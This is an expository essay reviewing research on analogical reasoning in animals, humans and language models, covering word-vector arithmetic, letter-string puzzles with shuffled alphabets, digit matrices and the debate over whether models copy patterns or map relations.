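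To rank the candidates, researchers would have to measure all of them in the same individuals, or train one and see whether the others improve. Most experiments test one ability in one or two species. The 2007 comparison covered many abilities but did not test analogy. Training studies come closer, and Wasserman (2008, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*) suggested that animals might get further if they had the early experiences that prepare children for relational thought. If he is right, some of the difference that Penn and colleagues attribute to the human mind comes from early experience.

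In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf called it premature to trace all the differences between human and animal minds to one trait. He also pointed out that the gap looks so wide because our closest relatives, the other hominids, are all extinct. Researchers can't test whether recursion, shared plans and analogy appeared together or one after another in those species, and living apes split from our line before any of those species arose.

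The animal evidence narrows reading (b), that only humans have analogy. If any matching of relations counts as analogy, baboons and crows match pairs well enough to refute that reading. It could still be true of analogy in Holyoak's stricter sense, mainly because the only strong counterexample is Sarah's success on tool problems, which nobody has repeated.

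## How does making an analogy differ from copying a pattern?

Penn and colleagues doubted that baboons compare relations, because the animals could make the same choices by following a simpler rule about how varied each display looks. Critics raise the same doubt about learning machines, whose correct answers may come from statistical matching.

### The charge against learned models

In the 2019 Scientific American essay *AI's Big Challenge*, Garrett Kenyon, a neuroscientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote that deep neural networks show "no capacity to learn by analogy" and called analogy the basis of all intelligence. A network trained to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which every dog wears a shiny tag may learn to detect tags and nothing about dogs. Kenyon also cited researchers at Brown University whose networks failed to learn the concept of sameness and instead memorised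 templates of their training images. Although this evidence came from networks that sort images, Kenyon drew a conclusion about all deep neural networks, predicting that truly intelligent machines would be nothing like them.

Mitchell, the co-author of Copycat, made a more careful case in *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, a July 2021 interview in Quanta Magazine. She said a network that has processed millions of pictures of bridges can probably recognise a new one, but can't extend this to "bridging the gender gap". She called this limit the barrier of meaning. AI systems, she said, imitate understanding under some conditions and fail under others, and people avoid such failures by mapping something they know onto something new. Asked whether language models would learn to abstract if they had enough data, she said she didn't think so.

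In the textbook Deep Learning with Python, the machine-learning researcher François Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Local generalisation is handling inputs that vary in ways the training examples already covered, such as a cat photographed in different light. Extreme generalisation is adapting to a new kind of situation with little or no new data. A network might need thousands or millions of practice launches to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

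Chollet compares a trained network to a database that can also interpolate, or fill in the gaps between its entries. It can write Python code in the voice of a pirate by combining a stored method with a stored style. The comparison explains some odd mistakes. For months after its release in late 2022, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the usual trick question has one kilo of each.

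The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati tested the charge experimentally. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), which expands a 2023 blog post, he described what language models do as "approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what it stores, whereas a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from patterns in its training text. This lets it produce new combinations, and also false ones.

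Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, problems from Blocks World, in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. The model solved about 30 percent. The researchers then renamed the actions and objects but kept the logic the same. GPT-4's success rate collapsed, while ordinary planning programs were unaffected by the new names.

The result on the renamed problems is better evidence than a wrong answer to a riddle, because renaming separates a problem's wording from its relations. People would probably also find the renamed problems harder, since familiar words help them keep track of what each action does. GPT-4 depended heavily on those words, but it may still have represented some relations. Kambhampati grants that the same doubt arises with people. Asking job candidates why manhole covers are round may once have revealed something about their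 reasoning, but now it mostly reveals whether they have practised on old interview questions.

### What newer systems changed

Kenyon's prediction has failed. In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that AI systems now beat most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. These systems are deep neural networks. Chollet's claim that a language model is helpless without a direct equivalent in its training data is also hard to maintain. In 2026 an AI system settled Paul Erdős's old unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The system combined two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried.

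Mitchell discussed that proof in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She said she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could get this far, and she considers it creative to combine two unexpected ideas and get something that works. She also recalled EURISKO, an early program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to find the few good ones. Nobody outside the company knows how many wrong paths the newer system tried. Even if it tried many, it had to recognise the one that worked, which by Mitchell's account EURISKO couldn't do.

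Her 2021 objection was about transfer, the use of knowledge from one domain in another. She now says she doesn't know how to discuss transfer for a model trained on nearly everything, especially in mathematics, because nobody can say what would count as unfamiliar. But in a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that language models don't yet have the capacity for analogy and world modelling that novelty requires. As an example of what is missing, she described a chatbot that writes a coherent short story and then makes strange mistakes when asked about it.

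The bridge example no longer distinguishes making an analogy from copying a pattern. Current language models can use "bridging the gender gap" correctly, but the phrase is so common that they could have learned it as a unit. A fair test would need a new figure of speech.

*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) extends Kambhampati's argument to models that write out long chains of steps before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment from his laboratory in which researchers replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati therefore calls such steps "mumblings". This is a serious criticism of treating a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer, whereas his earlier criticism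 was that the answers were wrong.

A single model may also combine reasoning and retrieval. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) measured how strongly each influences the answers of reasoning models. Retrieval had more influence in models trained to imitate another model's answers, while reasoning had more influence in larger models and in those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

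### Sharing weights

Roland Memisevic, an AI researcher, argues nearly the opposite of what Kenyon argues. His *Metaphors we learn by* (2022) starts from a technique that almost every neural network uses, applying the same weights to many different inputs.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the first layer of a network has as many units as there are numbers, and each unit connects to every number, the layer needs 150,528 × 150,528 weights, or about 23 billion. The layer can instead use small detectors that slide across the whole picture, each looking at a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at a time. Each detector needs 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 weights, so 300 different detectors need 90,000.

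Sharing weights leaves a network with fewer to set, which helps it generalise because it has more training examples for each one. Sharing also means that whatever a detector learns about an edge in one corner of a picture applies in every other corner. Memisevic sees this as analogy-making in Hofstadter's sense, since the network treats something new as a case of something familiar. The same holds for whole tasks. Engineers often train a network on a large collection of labelled photographs, then reuse most of its layers for a job with few examples. A network that produces its output one step at a time can also treat an unfamiliar task as a version of one it has already learned.

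Memisevic's account explains well why networks don't need a separate entry for every input. But as a claim about analogy, it has the same problem as Hofstadter's broad definition, which counts even an image classifier's work as analogy. An edge detector responds to the same arrangement of light and dark wherever it appears in a picture, so it matches by surface similarity. The engineer who chose to slide the detector across the picture had already decided that all positions were equivalent.

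On the narrower definition, sharing weights helps a model make analogies but is not itself analogy. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so anything it learns about the word "owes" in one sentence is available in all the others. This doesn't guarantee that it has learned who owes whom.

### An ability borrowed from people

Holyoak takes a middle position. His account of how a network can learn about relations by predicting text also applies to analogies and metaphors, because human writing is full of them. A model is better at finishing the sentence "If the company is a ship, then the chief executive is the..." if it has learned how the roles in a ship's crew correspond to those in a firm.

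But the ability would then come from people. Holyoak calls it "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence", because people wrote the text, built the computers and designed the networks. He sees no reason to expect the same system to start thinking analogically without human writing, as our ancestors once did.

Holyoak is probably right about where models' ability comes from, but its origin doesn't tell us what the ability is. A pupil who learned long division from a teacher can still divide. Children borrow too, if Gentner is right that they discover many relations by asking why adults use one word for two different situations. Humans as a species, however, had nobody to borrow from. Holyoak's argument therefore supports the historical claim that analogy arose without a teacher only in biological minds. It leaves open whether a model trained on what those minds produced makes analogies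 of its own.

Holyoak calls today's models imitation machines, but he also describes solving an analogy as a sophisticated form of imitation, in which the new situation imitates the better-known one. Someone who explains a circuit as plumbing copies the relations between pressure, width and flow, but not the water. So the criticism that a machine only copies patterns is incomplete unless the critic says which patterns it copies.

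### Hofstadter on language models

People on both sides quote Hofstadter, whose opinion has changed more than once. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of moves. A program that composed in Chopin's style alarmed him more, because many of the teachers at a leading music school mistook its mazurka for one by Chopin. In 2014 he told AI researchers at Google that he was "terrified". Mitchell described the meeting in a 2019 book, and commenters on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quote her account.

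That post takes its title from a June 2023 interview. Hofstadter had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, but *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records him saying that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He was most surprised that signals in these networks travel only from input to output, because he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from such a design. He wondered whether the human mind was less mysterious than he had supposed.

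His surprise makes sense given his theory that thinking is a loop that keeps returning to its own contents. A language model has a limited loop, since it takes in each piece of text it has produced before producing the next. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, classes this as mere feedback. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, had concluded that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence, but language models became able to discuss themselves as a by-product of training, without anyone having to build self-reference into them.

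Hofstadter's statements since then point in different directions. In June, Horgan (2025) asked him in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* whether ChatGPT still scared him. He said yes, and that all of today's AI and its momentum scared him too. In July 2025, *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* by Marcus included a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. Hofstadter wrote that the passages he had received sounded "empty and flat" and that nothing in them resembled genuine thinking. He blamed the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, which is people's readiness to find a mind behind fluent text.

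A person can fear what machines may soon do and still find their prose about consciousness hollow. But the letter is a judgement about one kind of text, made up mostly of science-fiction clichés. Neither it nor the interviews address whether a language model can map one situation onto another, so they are poor evidence for either side.

### Arithmetic with words

Word vectors are a simple enough case to show what a machine can get from statistics. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program sets the numbers by counting or predicting which words appear near one another in a large body of text. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. Two are enough to show the idea:

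| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) |
| woman | (1, 1) |
| king | (3, 0) |
| queen | (3, 1) |

In this toy example the first number stands roughly for rank and the second for gender. To solve "man is to woman as king is to what?", subtract man from king and add woman:

(3, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1)

The result is the position of "queen". The steps from man to woman and from king to queen are both (0, 1), so the four points form a parallelogram. David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed this rule as a theory of human analogy in 1973. Interest revived around 2013, when researchers found that vectors learned from text could sometimes solve such puzzles, even though the programs had no built-in definitions of gender or royalty.

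The rule works less well than the toy example suggests. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that the calculated point often lies closest to one of the words in the question. Suppose that woman is at (1, 0.4) and queen at (3.2, 0.9), with the other two words unchanged. The rule then gives (3, 0.4), which is closer to king than to queen. Programs still answer "queen" because their designers exclude the words in the question from the possible answers. Anna Rogers and colleagues added in 2017 that the expected answers tend to be predictable from how similar the given words are to one another, so a solver may succeed by choosing a close neighbour of "king".

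The rule can be only approximate for some relations, because no fixed step can represent them exactly. If "is the opposite of" were one step, d, then happy + d = sad and sad + d = happy. Together these give 2d = 0, so "happy" and "sad" would have the same vector. Likewise, a single step from a category to its members would take "flower" to both "tulip" and "rose", so those two words would have the same vector.

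People don't follow the parallelogram rule closely either. In 2020, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's answers to 846 word analogies and found that closeness to the third word predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram did. In March 2026, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues asked whether the rule or the people were at fault, in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave the same problems to six language models, 40 times each, and had 390 people rate how well the completed analogies kept the relation.

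Raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human ones, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. These small differences came from the weaker human answers. People's answers varied more, and 64 percent of them were the most common answer to the problem, compared with 85 percent for the models. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model beat the humans and two did slightly worse.

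The answers that fitted the parallelogram better also got higher ratings, while closeness to the third word didn't explain the models' advantage. The researchers measured this with GloVe, a set of word vectors published in 2014 and separate from the six models. Parallelograms inside the four models whose internals they could examine predicted the ratings much less well. So the support claimed in the title is for the rule as a description of good answers. It isn't evidence that a language model, or a person, reaches an answer by adding and subtracting vectors.

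Liu and colleagues also argue that the models were probably not copying, since people had never given 59 percent of the distinct answers that only models produced. For "beggar is to poverty as child is to what?", the models' most common answer was "innocence", which no person had offered. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an answer missing from one experiment could still be common in the training text, where "child" and "innocence" often appear together.

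### From recall to roles

"Queen" is the right answer on several different methods, which form a ladder from plain copying to analogy in the strict sense.

| What the solver relies on | How it reaches "queen" | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of an item | Repeats the answer from a copy of the puzzle in its training text | Any puzzle the text did not contain |
| Surface likeness | Picks a word close to "king" | Cases where a close word has the wrong relation, such as "prince" |
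| Interpolation among learned features | Applies a learned step from male to female | Cases that depend on who does what to whom |
| A relation bound to roles | Represents "female counterpart of", with man and king in one role and woman and queen in the other | Situations that need re-representation before their relations match |

The difference between learned features and roles is easiest to see in sentences. In "The bank lent the student money" and "The student lent the bank a pen", the bank in the first sentence corresponds to the student in the second, since both are lenders. A solver that represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors can't identify this match, because bank + lent + student gives the same total in any order. It would probably choose the bank, which appears in both sentences and is a typical lender. Language models also receive the order of the words, so they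 have the information they need to bind the roles, but they have to learn to use it.

Networks can learn role-based rules from statistics. Take sentences like "Ann lent Bob a drill, so Bob must return it to Ann". With 1,000 names there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs of lender and borrower. A network that stored each pair separately would need an enormous amount of text and would fail on any pair not in its training text. A network that learned that the item goes back to whoever fills the lender's role would get every pair right with far fewer weights. Training can therefore favour the role-based solution even though no one programmed it. Liu and colleagues cite studies that extracted internal patterns representing a task's relation from language models, though such a pattern does not necessarily link each role to whoever fills it.

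Training can also produce only an approximation. Chollet's example is a network that learns to add from hundreds of thousands of sums. It becomes very accurate but keeps making mistakes because it hasn't learned the carrying procedure that children learn at school. Similarly, a network may handle lending correctly when a bank lends to a student but make mistakes when the student lends to the bank.

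Saying that a model "learned this from statistics" therefore doesn't distinguish word vectors from a network that memorises or one that binds roles, because it is true of all three. People also learn much of what they know about relations from repeated examples, including the words that help three-year-olds to match pairs. The useful evidence comes from problems on which the four methods give different answers. The word analogies in the 2026 study are evidence against surface likeness as the whole explanation, because the models' advantage shrank when their answers lay closer to the third word than people's did. But these analogies don't show whether a model used learned features or bound roles, since "king" and "queen" carry their gender and rank wherever they appear. Kambhampati's renamed planning problems come closer to showing this, because an invented name carries no such features and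 only the stated relations show what each object does.

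## Can language models solve letter puzzles unlike those they were trained on?

When a letter-string analogy uses a reordered alphabet, the solver can't rely on the usual order and has to consult the alphabet printed with the puzzle. Kambhampati's invented names similarly kept solvers from relying on familiar terms in planning problems. Researchers began giving language models reordered-alphabet puzzles in 2023, after GPT-3 had beaten university students on puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet.

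### GPT-3 against the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They gave the model no practice on the puzzles. In the letter puzzles, which 57 students also tried, a string changed in one of six ways, and later studies kept the same six:

| Change | Example in the ordinary alphabet |
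|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd becomes abcde |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | abcd becomes abce |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | bcde becomes acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde becomes abcde |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe becomes abcde |
| Sort | adcbe becomes abcde |

In the simplest puzzles, the solver only had to make the same change to other letters. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl becomes ijkm. Harder puzzles had as many as three complications, such as doubled letters, a reversed order or numbers in place of letters. With doubled letters, iijjkkll becomes iijjkkmm.

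GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so on a puzzle that half the students solved, GPT-3 would succeed about 64 percent of the time. It also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, which are number grids with a missing cell. Its odds on these were 1.88 times the students' when solvers had to produce the answer, and 6.27 times when they chose from a list. Some students outscored GPT-3, and one answered every matrix problem correctly.

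The model also tended to struggle with the same problems as the students. Both found matrices with rising or falling digits harder than matrices without them, and both did worse when a matrix combined more kinds of rule. Across the types of letter puzzle, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.7. Webb and colleagues saw signs of a human-like process in this. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suggested another cause. People may have written fewer solutions to puzzles they find hard, and a model that learned from those solutions would have trouble with the same puzzles.

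Hodel and West's larger complaint was that GPT-3 might have been trained on the puzzles. The digit matrices were new, but Webb and colleagues had acknowledged to the journal's reviewers that GPT-3's training data might include letter-string puzzles, because a number of web pages discuss them.

### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet into this order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

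They also doubled the size of the steps, so that a letter moved two places instead of one. Here is a puzzle of this kind. If qahv becomes qahm, what does kwbf become? A solver could go through these steps:

1. Compare qahv with qahm. The first three letters stay the same and v turns into m.
2. Find v and m in the shuffled alphabet. The order there is v, g, m, so the last letter has moved two places forward.
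3. Match the two strings. The letters q, a, h and v are neighbours in this alphabet, and so are k, w, b and f, so f corresponds to v.
4. Move f two places forward, past z to t. The answer is kwbt.

The likely wrong answers each come from a different shortcut:

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| kwbm | Copies the letter m without asking how it relates to v |
| kwbz | Moves one place forward, as in most familiar puzzles of this kind |
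| kwbh | Finds the right rule but uses the ordinary alphabet, where h is two places after f |

Hodel and West gave such puzzles to 121 students at the University of Washington and to GPT-3, which attempted 50 of each type. The students did about as well as on ordinary puzzles. GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on four of the six types. It stayed near its original accuracy on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, whose answers use only letters already in the question.

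Because these puzzles combined a new alphabet with larger steps, they don't show which of the two caused the trouble. When Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet but kept the steps at one place, GPT-3 retained at least 30 percent of its original accuracy on five of the six types. They took this as evidence that the model could handle a shuffled alphabet, but the standard is lenient, since a model that had lost two-thirds of its accuracy would meet it.

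Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from symbols that have no usual order. Each of their 263 participants, recruited online, solved 14 puzzles. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabets became less familiar. The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, most steeply with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4 percent of the puzzles, GPT-3 48.8 percent, GPT-4 45.2 percent and GPT-3.5 35.0 percent.

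People lost much of this advantage on harder puzzles. They solved 35.8 percent of puzzles with one complication, compared with 27.1 percent for GPT-4, and with three complications the figures were 26.0 and 19.5 percent. People also did noticeably worse when the one-complication puzzles used symbols. So the finding that people apply a rule equally well in an unfamiliar alphabet holds only for simple rules.

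The comparison also depends on which people take the test. On the simplest puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than both the Los Angeles students and the GPT models. GPT-3 may therefore have outperformed people in the original study partly because of who was tested.

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) found similar results in an independent replication, also called *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Webb and colleagues' materials to Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. Like GPT-3, it outperformed people on digit matrices, but it did not beat them on letter strings. An open model matters for such checks because OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell finished their experiments, so nobody outside the company could repeat all of the original work.

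### A blank in the wrong place

In one of two changes to the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols. This made almost no difference for people or models. GPT-4 solved 81.0 percent with digits and 79.2 percent with symbols. The result supports Webb and colleagues, because a model that relied on familiar number patterns should have done worse with symbols.

The other change moved the blank, which in the original puzzles was always at the bottom right, as in 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a blank. In the new version it could be anywhere, for instance in the middle of the second row, but the rules stayed the same. Among the 301 people who took part in the matrix experiments, accuracy rose slightly, from 71.5 to 77.1 percent. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell by almost as much.

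This may be because language models are trained to predict the next piece of text. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, but when the blank is in the middle, the model has to go back and fill a gap. GPT-4 could find the blank, correctly giving its position in all nine trials of a simple check. It seems to have had a procedure for completing patterns that worked mainly in reading order. Someone who understood that each row repeats one digit could fill in any missing copy equally easily.

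This is the strongest result against the early GPT models, because the variant is slight and requires no extra knowledge to solve. The models may still have had some grasp of the rules, since 47.7 percent is far above chance on a puzzle with so many possible answers.

### Was the trouble analogy or counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to count to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, a skill that solvers need but the test is not meant to measure.

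The researchers tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. On the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, GPT-4 alone scored 21.7 percent. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people who took the same test. When the researchers told the code-running version not to use code, it scored 22.5 percent, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

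Nobody told GPT-4 to use code for this purpose. On the puzzle about qahv, it wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position, counting from zero. The program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for qahv and 12, 13, 14, 17 for qahm. GPT-4 stated that the last letter had moved from 15 to 17, then wrote a second program that added 2 to the position of f and returned t.

The mistakes also fit the counting explanation. In an earlier version of the study, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describe ten puzzles in which the solver had to extend a sequence with a letter two places on. GPT-4 failed nine of them, each time using a gap of one place without running code to measure it. It ran the code on the tenth and got it right. Ten puzzles is a small sample, and the whole code experiment in that version used only 120 because the researchers had to mark the long answers by hand.

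The earlier version also answers the worry that GPT-4 had already seen Hodel and West's puzzles, which were public before its training ended. With code, the model did about equally well on a second shuffled alphabet the researchers made up. Versions whose training ended before and after the puzzles appeared did about equally badly without code.

Lewis and Mitchell had two answers to the counting argument. They had already checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by printing an alphabet and asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 got 100 percent of the "next" questions right and at least 97 percent of the "before" questions. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), an earlier study with 136 participants, broke the results down further. GPT-4's worst score was 93 percent, on letters whose neighbor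 in the alphabet had changed. GPT-3.5 did worse, and when two letters had moved, it got only 49 percent of the "before" questions about them right.

They also objected that counting isn't part of the task. To solve a letter puzzle, one only has to see what "next" means in the alphabet on the page, not work out that b is the sixth letter. When Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the letter puzzles, they had written that the problems "should not depend on arithmetical facts about letters".

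The two sides' results seem to conflict because they asked GPT-4 different questions. GPT-4 almost always named the next letter correctly, but when Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, from two places back to two places forward, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, worse than picking one of those distances at random. To name the letter after v, a model can find v in the printed alphabet and copy the letter that follows. To say how m relates to v, it has to find both letters and work out the distance between them. A letter puzzle requires the second skill, because the solver has to discover what happened to v before doing the same to f.

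The check on "next" and "before" shows that GPT-4 could apply a relation when someone named it, but not that it could recognise the relation for itself. Webb and colleagues' measurement suggests that it usually could not. Whether this was a failure of analogy depends on which steps count as part of analogy. In Sternberg's model, inferring the relation between the first two terms is one of the steps, so a solver who can't do it has failed at analogy. Webb and colleagues regard locating the letters as preparation for analogy. The same disagreement arose earlier over hand-written descriptions, when Hofstadter's side held that finding the right description is part of making an analogy.

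Difficulty with counting explains less about errors on puzzles in which letters move one place. The solver only has to see that the new letter comes directly after the old one, a relation GPT-4 handled very well in the check. The simplest puzzles in Lewis and Mitchell's study were of this kind, and GPT-4 was still less accurate on them when the alphabet changed.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, provide the best evidence on this point, because they tested knowledge of the alphabet and analogy separately in the same models. They gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models five short puzzles in each of three alphabets. One alphabet was the ordinary Latin one, one was Greek, and one was a row of symbols such as a star, a percent sign and a question mark. The children heard that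 the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code. The share of correct answers was as follows:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did worse than GPT-4o on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but better on puzzles with symbols. Unlike GPT-4o, they did no worse when the characters were unfamiliar.

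Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly for the letters one and two places before and after a given letter. All four did worse at two places than at one, as the counting explanation predicts. But Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, while its accuracy on analogies fell by a third from Latin letters to symbols. GPT-4o knew the order of the Greek letters well but still did much worse on Greek puzzles than on Latin ones. Difficulty with counting therefore explains only part of the loss in accuracy.

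The comparison between people and models was not perfectly even. The models were given the names of the Greek letters, such as "alpha", where people saw the letters themselves, and only the models were given a worked example. More importantly, the researchers limited each model to about ten short pieces of text per answer, which left no room to work through the problem, while people could look back at the alphabet freely. The experiments by Hodel and West and by Lewis and Mitchell also cut the models off after the answer. Lewis and Mitchell defended quick, simple questions as the fairest test of whether a model reasons about new problems without training, and noted that Webb and colleagues had said much the same. That choice made sense, but it means that the failures came from models that had to answer immediately.

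Webb and colleagues' remaining argument was that the code itself involved a kind of analogy. By turning letters into numbers, GPT-4 recast a strange problem as a familiar one, and people also solve new problems through this kind of re-representation. The argument has some merit, since no one suggested the conversion. However, finding an item's position in a list is a very common programming task, so GPT-4 had probably seen it done very often. Once the letters had become 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, the rest of the puzzle was easy for any system that handles number sequences. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could turn an unfamiliar puzzle into one it could solve, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could follow the relation in the original letters.

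People and the models also made different kinds of errors. Many puzzles have a second sensible answer. Suppose xklyw becomes xylkw. In the shuffled alphabet, this sorts the letters, so hrqaj should become jrqah. But a solver could also see it as swapping the second and fourth letters, and answer haqrj. Lewis and Mitchell found that 39 percent of people's wrong answers followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. When GPT-4 used code, its share rose to 38 percent, so its errors, too, became more like people's.

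The title of Lewis and Mitchell's journal article, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), is narrower than that of their preprint and limits the claim to the models they had tested. This was prudent, because at least one later model solves nearly all such letter puzzles.

### Five newer models

In 2026 Long and colleagues gave the shuffled-alphabet test to five newer models from five companies. Each model answered 600 puzzles with one-place steps and 600 with two-place steps, 100 for each of the six types of change.

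| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.67% | 29.50% |

The people in Webb and colleagues' 2025 study solved 51.5 percent of the two-place puzzles. Four of the five models did better, GPT-5.4 by a very wide margin, and GLM-5.3 did much worse. Long and colleagues tested no people themselves and treat the human figure only as a rough reference. It is also a modest standard, because Hodel and West's students had much less trouble with the same kind of puzzle.

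GPT-5.4's result shows that language models can solve these puzzles. A model that had only memorised the ordinary alphabet would answer kwbh to the example above and fail nearly every puzzle about successors. Applying a fixed, learned step from each letter to the next wouldn't work either, since the step from v to g in the shuffled alphabet has no counterpart in ordinary text. To get 584 of 600 two-place puzzles right, a model has to keep track of each letter's place in the alphabet it has been shown.

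It is less clear how GPT-5.4 does this, because Long and colleagues don't report whether any of the models could run code, though they warn that such tools matter when comparing studies. If GPT-5.4 ran code, its score extends what GPT-4 did with code in 2024. If it didn't, written reasoning now succeeds where it failed for GPT-4. The amount of reasoning matters, since GPT-5.4 scored 89.33 percent on one-place puzzles at the low effort setting, which makes it reason less before answering, and 99.17 percent at the high one. But taking longer doesn't guarantee accuracy, as GLM-5.3 was both the slowest and the least accurate of the five models on these puzzles, taking about a minute on each.

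Long and colleagues used one shuffled alphabet throughout, taken from a benchmark and public since 2023. A newer model may have seen that alphabet often enough in its training text to learn its order, and it would then no longer be unfamiliar. Webb and colleagues ruled this out for GPT-4 by using a second alphabet, but Long and colleagues did not repeat the check. Memorisation probably does not explain all of GPT-5.4's score, because the models' scores varied so widely on the same public material. Using a new alphabet for every puzzle would be an easy way to settle the question.

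The weaker models may also have lost some points because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer per puzzle. Most models did worst on puzzles that ask the solver to fix a sequence. With two-place steps, Qwen3.8-27B got 3 percent of these right and GLM-5.3 got 7 percent. In Webb and colleagues' 2024 experiment, GPT-4 with code failed all ten puzzles of this type, but each answer followed a sensible alternative rule. Some of the newer models' failures could be of the same kind, but checking this would require reading their answers.

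Shuffled alphabets are also a narrow test of analogy, because the only relation in them is order. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles that pair words with symbols instead. In one, "horse" and "cat" go with four stars, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two, and the solver has to say what goes with "human". The answer is two stars, because the number of symbols matches the number of legs and mammals get stars. The solver must work out which facts about the animals matter, which letter puzzles don't require. The best models matched people in several versions of these tasks, but in a related set they lost more accuracy than people did when the researchers reordered the rows or added an irrelevant one.

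## Do language models follow the relations in stories and metaphors, or the wording?

Letter puzzles contain little besides order, whereas a story also has motives, causes and consequences. In 1993 Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus published 18 sets of short stories that test whether people follow the causes in a story. They include the tale of the hawk Karla and the hunter, and one about a mule called Julius.

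| Story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Source | Julius sees some pears and suspects that they are rotten. He wants to fetch a few to find out, but they are too high for him, and he is disappointed. |
| Same causes | Cindy sees some records in a shop and suspects that they are bad. She wants to buy them to find out, but they cost too much, and she is disappointed. |
| Different causes | Cindy wants some records, but they cost too much. She gets over her disappointment and decides that they are probably boring. |

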